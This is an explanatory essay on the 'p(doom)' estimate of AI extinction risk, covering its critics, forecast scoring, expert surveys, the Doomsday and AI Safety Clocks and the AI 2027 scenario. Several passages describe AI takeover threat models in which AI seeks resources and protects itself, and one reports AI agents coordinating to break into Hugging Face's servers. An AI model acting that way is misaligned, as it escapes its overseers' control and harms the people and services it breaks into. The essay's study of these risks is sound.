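Eliezer Yudkowsky has one of the highest figures on the public lists, but he wishes people would stop using p(doom). According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post that reproduces his argument, he spent two decades telling people at parties to stop exchanging made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, and then they began exchanging p(doom)s instead. He compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and he notes that two people with the same number may expect very different events. He also argues that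 most people lack the calibration training needed to give a meaningful answer.

He also objects that producing the number may distort a person's thinking. He regards these estimates as rough log-odds, a scale on which going from 10% to 50% is as big a step as going from 50% to 90%, because each multiplies the odds by nine. He avoids forcing his own intuitions into that form. Some commenters were unconvinced, because writing down several numbers lets a person check whether they are consistent, as with the 0.07 and 0.98 above. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declines to answer because he isn't confident in his figure and thinks that asking for one on the spot makes such numbers seem more important than they are.

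Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One commenter's answer depended on how hard AGI is to build. If it needs systems far larger than today's, the commenter would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by China and the United States. If someone could build it for less than $50 million using a few published ideas, perhaps no policy would be enough. The answer reveals the commenter's views on the cost of AGI, who could enforce a ban and whether anyone could control the result, which a percentage would not.

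Other commenters had several objections to the question. It doesn't specify whether the policy is for the United Nations, American regulators or the staff of a few laboratories. It encourages people to look for one dramatic measure when several modest ones together might do more. "Prevent" is also unclear, because any policy leaves some risk, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether 10% or 1% would be acceptable. One critic compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, and it would have been more useful to ask which policies best supported peace.

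A defender replied that if you ask how to fix a door, you want to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that replacing it will work. But people know far more about doors than about superintelligence. The post's author admits that the question is also harder to answer than p(doom), since most people who follow the subject already have a rough probability in mind. The question would work well in a long interview, but the answers would be too long for a headline.

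### Is p(doom) any vaguer than "worried"?

Defenders reply that p(doom) is no vaguer than the phrases that would replace it. "I'm worried about AI risk" also leaves out the outcome, the date and the conditions, and few people object when someone is "worried about climate change". Two people who say 50% may mean different things, but both are describing something alarming, and either can define the term in one sentence.

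The critics answer that vagueness does less harm when it is obvious than when a number hides it. Someone who hears "I'm worried" knows that the speaker hasn't explained much, but "40%" sounds complete, so the listener may not think to ask what it refers to. Another forum user imagines two people who meet at a party, each of whom has averaged a set of numbers. Before they speak, they know that they know nothing about each other's numbers. Once they learn that both averages are seven, they assume they agree, although the two sets may have nothing in common.

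The defence works for a listener who is only deciding whether to take AI risk seriously, because every figure in Nora's table is alarming. But anyone who wants to compare Nora with a colleague, average their estimates or check whether she has changed her mind since last year needs to know which cell of the table her number came from. The public lists encourage such comparisons but don't always give that information.

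### Three more exact wordings

Suppose Nora has been saying "My p(doom) is 10%" and wants to be clearer. She could name the event and the deadline by saying, "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036." This is still a single number that fits in a headline, and Hubinger's post already used similar wording. It is only slightly harder to remember, although people who repeat it may drop or change the deadline. Her listeners still can't tell what a treaty would achieve. *AI as Normal Technology* also objects that no validated method produces such figures, and more exact wording doesn't answer that objection.

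A conditional pair would include the treaty: "The risk by 2036 is about one in eight if governments allow superintelligence, and close to zero if they ban it." This version is the most useful for a legislator, but it has two numbers to remember, and people are more likely to repeat the larger one alone. The conditions may also need explaining. Christiano once put the chance of takeover at 50% if nobody made any policy effort to avoid it, compared with 22% given realistic efforts, and then admitted that it wasn't clear what "no effort" would mean.

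Her third option is to give a range, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends for most people. Words like "unlikely" mean different things to different listeners, and an exact percentage implies more confidence than most speakers have. If Nora thinks the odds behind her 10% could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, she should say "somewhere between 1% and 50%". That is honest, but it gives people no single number to repeat, and a headline writer will probably choose one end.

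After someone misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, Scott Alexander gave a more detailed forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The forecast should be clear to anyone who reads all of it, but few will remember all seven numbers.

King would save exact descriptions for people who understand probability and use no figures with anyone else. In 2024, he suggested phrases such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Jacob Coxon used almost the same words in his widely read resignation post in September 2026, accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios.

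## Whether the estimates rest on evidence

A percentage sounds calculated in a way that a slogan like "gambling with our lives" does not. Jake Gold, who builds AI infrastructure in San Francisco, complained about this in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), days after Hubinger's post. He thinks most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of a research team assume it is an expert estimate. Yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the COVID pandemic could at least draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology.

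Shendruk calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She writes that the odds of dying in a plane crash come from over a century of safety data, while a p(doom) rests only on the speaker's reputation. She doesn't think averaging the estimates helps either, because it turns many baseless numbers into one. That goes a little too far, since averaging cancels errors in different directions. But it leaves any error that everybody shares, and for extinction estimates nobody can tell how much of the error is shared.

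Gold also objects that Hubinger left college only in 2019 and that Coxon has three years of experience training large models. This argument is weaker, because if no field can predict extinction by AI, a longer career in computing would not qualify anyone to do it. Hinton, who has had a long career in computing, also calls such estimates wild guesses.

### Three ways to defend a probability

The fullest version of the objection is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reissued in October 2026. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, any sensible person would ask for their evidence. They argue that a forecaster can answer a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, a theory or the forecaster's own judgement, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

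Past cases are a good basis for estimates in car insurance. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class, and may narrow the class by age or type of car. Another choice of class might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. No country had left the euro before 2015, but Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They accept that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree, since none is exactly right.

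A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help physicists work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it would not show whether people could control AGI.

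The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgement. A forecaster may have good reasons that are hard to put into words, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that those reasons must still come from past cases or from some view of how the world works. They read the explanations that forecasters gave in a large tournament on existential risk. These included the ideas that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to help computers run better, and that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. They conclude that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. This seems too harsh on people who have studied how AI systems misbehave, who probably know more than the rest of us about what could go wrong. But they would need to know much more to justify a percentage for the chance of human extinction.

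Their conclusion is narrower than the title may suggest. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can give probabilities for one-off events, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI's progress and effects. They don't accuse anyone of intending to mislead. They object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, but not to the forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private decisions. Their reason is that a state that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation. A company barred from releasing its models openly, for example, could fairly ask where the 10% came from.

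### Why a good track record isn't enough

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still say, "Trust me, I have been right before." Tournaments check such claims with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a low score is good. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the average score is

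expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster. If the true probability of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 5%, her error adds (0.05 − 0.001)², or about 0.0024, to her score. If she gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election when the true probability is 70%, her error adds 0.01. The Brier score therefore penalises a fifty-fold exaggeration of a rare danger about a quarter as much as a ten-point error about an election.

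The logarithmic score, the main alternative, depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is tougher on errors near zero:

| True probability | Stated probability | Average Brier penalty for the error | Average logarithmic penalty for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.0100 | 0.022 |

Here the exaggeration does about twice as much harm as the ordinary error. That is still not much if a government would treat a 5% risk as an emergency and refer a 0.1% risk to a committee.

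Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always states it, while the second never goes below 1% and so overstates the rarest risks. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster comes out ahead on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score. The second misstates the probability on only one question in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other questions outweighs the difference in skill.

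A habit of overstating rare risks can be detected if forecasts of rare events are scored separately from forecasts of ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect it, but their conclusion depends on mixing the two. If a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a thousand separate events that each have a 0.1% chance, she is predicting that about fifty will happen. Roughly one will, so the error would be obvious. AI risk can't be tested this way, because nobody can observe a thousand worlds that build superintelligence, and skill at forecasting rare floods may not carry over.

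Reciprocal scoring is one method for forecasts that take too long to check. Organisers reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, and in a test on the effects of COVID policies the method did as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would work for forecasts of extinction. With so little evidence to study, forecasters might start from the last published median and adjust it slightly. Their estimates would then converge even if nobody had learned anything. Kauk's language models, whose training data probably included published polls, may be an extreme case of this.

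Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise estimates, since the logarithmic score infinitely penalises someone who says 0% if the event happens, which gives an unsure forecaster reason to lean upwards. But leaning upwards doesn't necessarily make an estimate too high. A forecaster torn equally between 0.1% and 5% gets the best expected score by stating the mean, 2.55%, which is also the right figure for working out expected lives lost. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates as well, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

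### What the surveys asked

A survey can show what a group of people believe even if their beliefs are badly founded. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, including AI experts, specialists in other existential risks, and superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments. They forecast threats to humanity and spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

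It is unclear which group to believe. Superforecasters know less about AI, but past research found that trained forecasters usually do better than specialists, so Narayanan and Kapoor would favour the superforecasters if they had to trust anyone. Journalists sometimes report one group's estimate without saying that they have chosen it. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reported that the tournament had put the risk "near 3 per cent", which is the median for the AI experts alone.

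AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed a much larger and less select population. It ran the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues and sent out the next one in December 2024, but the results of that survey did not appear until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them.

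| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% | |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | 3% | |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Same | 4.75% | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Same, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |

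The median for the undated question doubled between the two surveys, which would make a good headline, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can easily be 5% if slightly under half of them say 10% or more, but it is at least 10% if slightly over half do. In the newer survey, 51% gave at least 10% across three versions of the question combined. So a small shift in opinion, or in who replied, could have moved the median from one round number to the next.

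Only about one researcher in ten responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Grace's team checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. That makes bias by age or nationality less likely, but it can't rule out a difference in worry. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says that misunderstandings, caused partly by an overly terse write-up of an earlier survey, have led people to underrate the method. The newer sample also probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, since these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found researchers' addresses.

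Grace doesn't put much weight on the exact figure. She told New Scientist that researchers' general belief in a more than tiny risk was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. That is a sensible reading of her data. But the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

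### How the wording changes the answer

The same researchers gave very different answers to questions that should have had similar ones. In the December 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second would come 56 years after the first. Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. If wording can shift researchers' answers by decades on a subject they study every day, their answers on extinction are unlikely to be more stable.

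The format of the answer may matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered AI Impacts' question. People picked a range instead of writing a number, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The mean was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, the organisers had added a phrase to the question about AI developing "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed between the surveys. Because of these other differences, nobody can say how much of the gap the ranges caused.

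Other surveys have let people answer in words. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results in Romanian. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, a third found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The researchers didn't have to invent a percentage, but "somewhat plausible" might mean 2% to one and 40% to another.

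Some experts decline to estimate the risk. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and a third group, which a median would leave out, said that too little is known to make an estimate.

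### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Despite the paper's title, he did not ask for a p(doom).

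The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users can control. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about switching AI off, and academics averaged 2.9. People who disagree over p(doom) may often be disagreeing about what sort of thing AI is, which might explain why months of argument in the tournament changed so few minds.

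The least worried were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety. Field found that 63% of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to survive and acquire resources. In his abstract, he writes that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match his table. He suggests that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who find an argument silly seldom learn its vocabulary. The sample is also small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

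Field's results also show that people's agreement with a statement about AI risk tells us little about how probable they think the risk is. Of his respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. These answers are consistent, because someone can think that 10% is an exaggeration and that 1% is high enough to worry about.

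Researchers who give a substantial probability may still worry more about other things. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. AI Impacts' respondents also disagreed about the best pace for AI development over the next five years: 34% wanted it faster, 34% slower and 29% about the same, although 72% wanted more safety research.

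### Building the number from steps

The invented forecaster Nora calculated her p(doom) by multiplying the probabilities of three steps instead of guessing it all at once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also describes a chain of steps, which starts when AI can do all economically valuable work better than people. The AI then takes over the most important decisions. If its goals don't match human wellbeing, extinction may follow at once, or years later when the AI learns something new or gains a new ability.

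They give reasons for each step. They argue that a takeover need not involve violence, because companies that keep slow human managers will lose business to those that hand their decisions to AI. They think AI trained to earn rewards would learn to seek resources and protect itself. They expect any takeover to be permanent, so people would have to get the AI's goals right beforehand. Giving these reasons has a real advantage over giving only a figure like "20%", because a reader who thinks companies will keep humans in charge, or that a takeover could be reversed, can say exactly which step they think is wrong.

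The multiplication is less helpful. Suppose a forecaster divides the path into five steps and gives each an 80% chance if the earlier ones happen. Her total is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 90% for each step it would be 59%, and with 60% it would be 8%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 80% or 90% sure that companies will hand over their decisions, yet that difference across all five steps nearly doubles the total. The calculation makes the total seem methodical, though it still depends on guesses.

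A chain also covers only the paths its maker thought of. Growiec and Prettner concentrate on takeover and say that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk. A list of steps about the AI's abilities and goals can also easily leave out the AI's surroundings. The same rogue system would do far more damage in a country that had connected its power stations and weapons to AI than in one that had kept manual controls.

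A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk has no clear "do nothing" case. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, and then estimate how much a space mission would reduce it. Climate scientists can do something similar with emissions. But AI companies try to make their systems obedient anyway in order to sell them, so two forecasters who fill in the same steps may have assumed different amounts of this safety work.

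Even when forecasters agree on the steps, they have to decide how to average. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates allowed for each input being wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not under 3%. He knew this was a radical claim, because he was entering a contest whose organisers considered 7% to 35% a plausible range.

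The choice of average matters a great deal. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the ordinary mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, is 1.4%. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, argued over which kind of average to use, and one of them saw reasonable arguments on both sides. The geometric mean makes sense for summarizing several experts' opinions when a few of them are extreme. But a person who gives the two possibilities even odds should act on the 10%, because they see an even chance that the risk is 20%. The choice matters much less for Growiec and Prettner, because their main conclusion, that the world should spend far more on AI safety, holds even if the risk is low.

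### Does refusing to estimate help?

Liron Shapira devoted a Doom Debates episode, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), to the essay and accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. In this view, people can start from a subjective probability without a reference class and revise it as evidence comes in. Even Gold concedes that such numbers can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs.

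Two people can update correctly on the same news and still disagree widely. Suppose both hear that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face's servers, and both think this is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each should double their odds. Someone who started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) moves to 2 to 9, or 18%, while someone who started at 1% moves to about 2%. Their estimates still differ about ninefold because they started tenfold apart, and the news did little to show whose starting estimate was right. Neither could show a sceptic why "twice as likely" was the right figure. Bayesian reasoning keeps each person's estimates consistent, but Narayanan and Kapoor ask why anyone else should rely on them.

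In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus argues instead that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal arguments. This is right about AI progress, but nobody would be left to record that a prediction of extinction had been correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. Another reader of their essay asks how they can know which way a policy would move the risk if nobody can estimate it. This may be the essay's weakest point. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible. The reader agrees, and asks why governments shouldn't also want policies that do some good if the danger is large. A minister deciding whether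 to allow a new AI system can't wait for a validated method for estimating the risk. If she allows the system, she is judging the risk tolerable, whether or not she puts a number on it.

The minister may not need an exact estimate, though. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has quoted a doctoral researcher who models AI risk and would start by working out a separate threshold for each decision. If requiring outside inspections makes sense at any risk above 0.1%, the minister only has to judge whether there are good grounds for thinking the risk is lower. That judgement is easier to explain to the companies that will bear the cost.

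### Forecasting smaller losses

Some forecasters ask about harms that people would survive, so the forecasts could be checked afterwards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. In the study, catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage to democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. IDM reported that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. They thought affordable countermeasures would bring all but five below 10%.

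Unlike Hubinger's, these forecasts can be tested against what happens by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. They aren't independent, since a bad year for cyberattacks would probably also be a bad year for disinformation, so the real figure should be lower. Even so, five years without a catastrophe would be evidence against the panel's estimates. Deaths and financial losses are fairly easy to count, but people could argue for decades about whether AI had done civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

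Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects for much the same reason, but warn that a question made easy to check may no longer be about anything important. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question's rules defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% estimate but thought it gave a government almost no useful information.

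Some forecasts concern harms between a $100 billion loss and extinction. In late spring 2026, according to a Bloomberg article on the Greek site Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population. The institute also asks the same people about nearer, less severe events and measures their accuracy. A good record on those questions would make a forecaster more credible about the next cyberattack. It would also be relevant to her forecast of 800 million deaths if such a disaster would grow out of failures like the ones she has been predicting. Her record would help little if a system that had always behaved well turned on people without warning, as some of those with the highest p(doom)s expect.

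## Clocks, dated scenarios and measured trends

People who doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction may still want a short way to convey the danger. A clock face, a year in a title or a rising line on a chart can do that without a p(doom).

### Minutes to midnight

The Doomsday Clock began at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. It has stood at 85 seconds, the closest yet, since 27 January 2026, when it moved forward by four seconds. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board chooses the time each year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the hands move forward or back depending on what people have done about threats that could end civilisation.

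The board's statement, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), lists nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology before "the potential threat of artificial intelligence". The longer discussion in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) treats AI as a disruptive technology and mentions that language models tend to make things up.

News audiences could easily get a different impression. The headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) names AI before climate change and nuclear war. *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), a newsletter from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, makes the figure sound like a judgment on AI companies. In September a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告* (2026), put "only 85 seconds from extinction" in the same headline as a comparison of AI to the atomic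 bomb. Nobody outside the board can tell whether the clock would still stand at 85 seconds if the board had left AI out of its discussions.

The clock doesn't show a probability, so the move from 89 to 85 seconds, though it looks precise, doesn't mean that the risk rose by any particular amount. The board also has little room left to move the hands forward. It can take smaller and smaller steps, or it can reach midnight, when a warning would be no use. It has more room to move them back, and the Bulletin moved the clock back to 17 minutes in 1991 as the Cold War ended. But one time covers every threat, so a successful AI treaty might not move the clock at all in a year when nuclear tensions rose.

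The Bulletin presents the clock as a symbol and a call to action. Its president, Alexandra Bell, said in January that change was "both necessary and possible" and that people must demand it from their leaders. If that is the purpose, the yearly announcement only has to start a discussion, and the seconds need not measure anything. Daniel Holz, a physicist at the University of Chicago who works with the Bulletin, takes a similar view of p(doom). When an interviewer asked him in September about researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10%, he was pleased that the world could finally begin to discuss such risks, according to 凤凰网. The clock gets into the news every January, but coverage alone can't show whether it changes anyone's opinion.

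IMD, a Swiss business school, borrowed the idea in September 2024 for a clock about AI alone. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* states that the original has been effective in raising awareness of nuclear risks, though without citing a study. Its own midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that acts without human oversight, could become dangerous to humanity. IMD follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, adds the opinions of experts, and considers how well AI can reason, how independently it can act and how much it can do in the physical world. Regulation counts too, and could in principle turn the clock back. So far it has only moved forward, as IMD (2025) and IMD (2026) record:

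| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of the reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models |
| December 2024 | 26 | First breakthroughs in AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful models such as DeepSeek's; deregulation in the United States |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5; agents in large companies; AI weapons |
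| March 2026 | 18 | Four major model releases in 25 days; more military use |

A clock that covers only AI is easier to interpret than one that also covers nuclear war, and IMD publishes its reasons with each change. It also claims to be more rigorous than people who give a p(doom), whose forecasts it describes as mostly speculative opinion. But somebody at IMD has to decide that a busy winter of AI news from thousands of feeds is worth two minutes and not five, and IMD's account of its method includes no formula for this. IMD also concedes that there are few, if any, true experts on the risk from AGI. Some of the news it considers has only a loose connection to uncontrolled AI, such as the job cuts at the payments company Block that it discussed in its March announcement.

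In the same announcement, IMD named developments that might move the clock next, including AI models that coordinate with one another. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face's servers. The clock was still at 18 minutes in early September. Perhaps IMD was waiting for its next regular review, but a reader who checked the clock that summer would have thought nothing had happened.

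People can also read a date into the clock. It moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that speed it would reach midnight in about September 2028. IMD warns that the clock does not predict dates, but its steady movement towards midnight encourages people to calculate one. Other clocks give different times, and no observation could show which is right. In February 2026, IMD's clock stood at 20 minutes to midnight, the Bulletin's at 85 seconds, and the one on *The AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), a page of the website INHUMAIN.AI, at eight minutes.

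### A year in the title

A calendar year at least refers to a specific time, so readers can check a dated scenario against events. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one such scenario. It quickly reached politicians, and in May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told Ross Douthat that he had read it. That is evidence of attention but hardly of action, since the administration he belongs to has mostly opposed restrictions on AI.

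The title of AI 2027 gives only the single year its authors thought most likely for AGI. They later added a note to the scenario to explain this and to say that their medians were somewhat later. Both can be true, because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it more likely than not that AGI will arrive after 2028.

The authors' forecasts for two stages on the way to superintelligence then moved away from 2027 and back. An "automated coder" is AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

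| When they gave it | Stage | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors: probably during 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the change in April came mainly from faster progress in programming than they had expected. The latest forecast, from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Someone who had seen only the title *AI 2027* would have been wrong about the authors' views at the start of 2026 and roughly right by the end, without learning anything new.

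The detail inside the scenario has been more useful than the title because it allowed the authors to check their predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. A score of 100% meant that a quantity was growing as fast as in the scenario, and 50% meant half as fast. In February they put overall quantitative progress at about 65%, and in July they raised it to about 75% as more data came in. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. February's score was already 75% when they counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category, but they considered that a worse guide.

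These percentages sound like marks in an exam, and 65% may look like a near failure. As a delay it is less dramatic. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and at 65% of the speed those months become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months,

which leads to December 2027. The authors accordingly expected the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029 if the pace held, though they also thought that growth in computing power might slow. At 75%, the same calculation puts them between about August 2027 and late 2028. A minister who thought the original scenario worth preparing for would have little reason to stop preparing because of a delay of this size.

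By November, events were behind the scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put progress on this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by then had been less than 4%. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so "five months ahead" is much less certain than it sounds.

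The year has helped in one respect, because people outside the project use the scenario as a common yardstick. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reporting METR's estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described the speed-up as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and his readers presumably knew what he meant. The scenario has also drawn criticism from Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside AI companies is falling further behind its curve. His evidence deserves an answer, but an argument about the curve can easily distract from the scenario's more important question of whether a company would shut down an AI that had begun to pursue its own goals, which would be just as urgent if the AI arrived in 2030.

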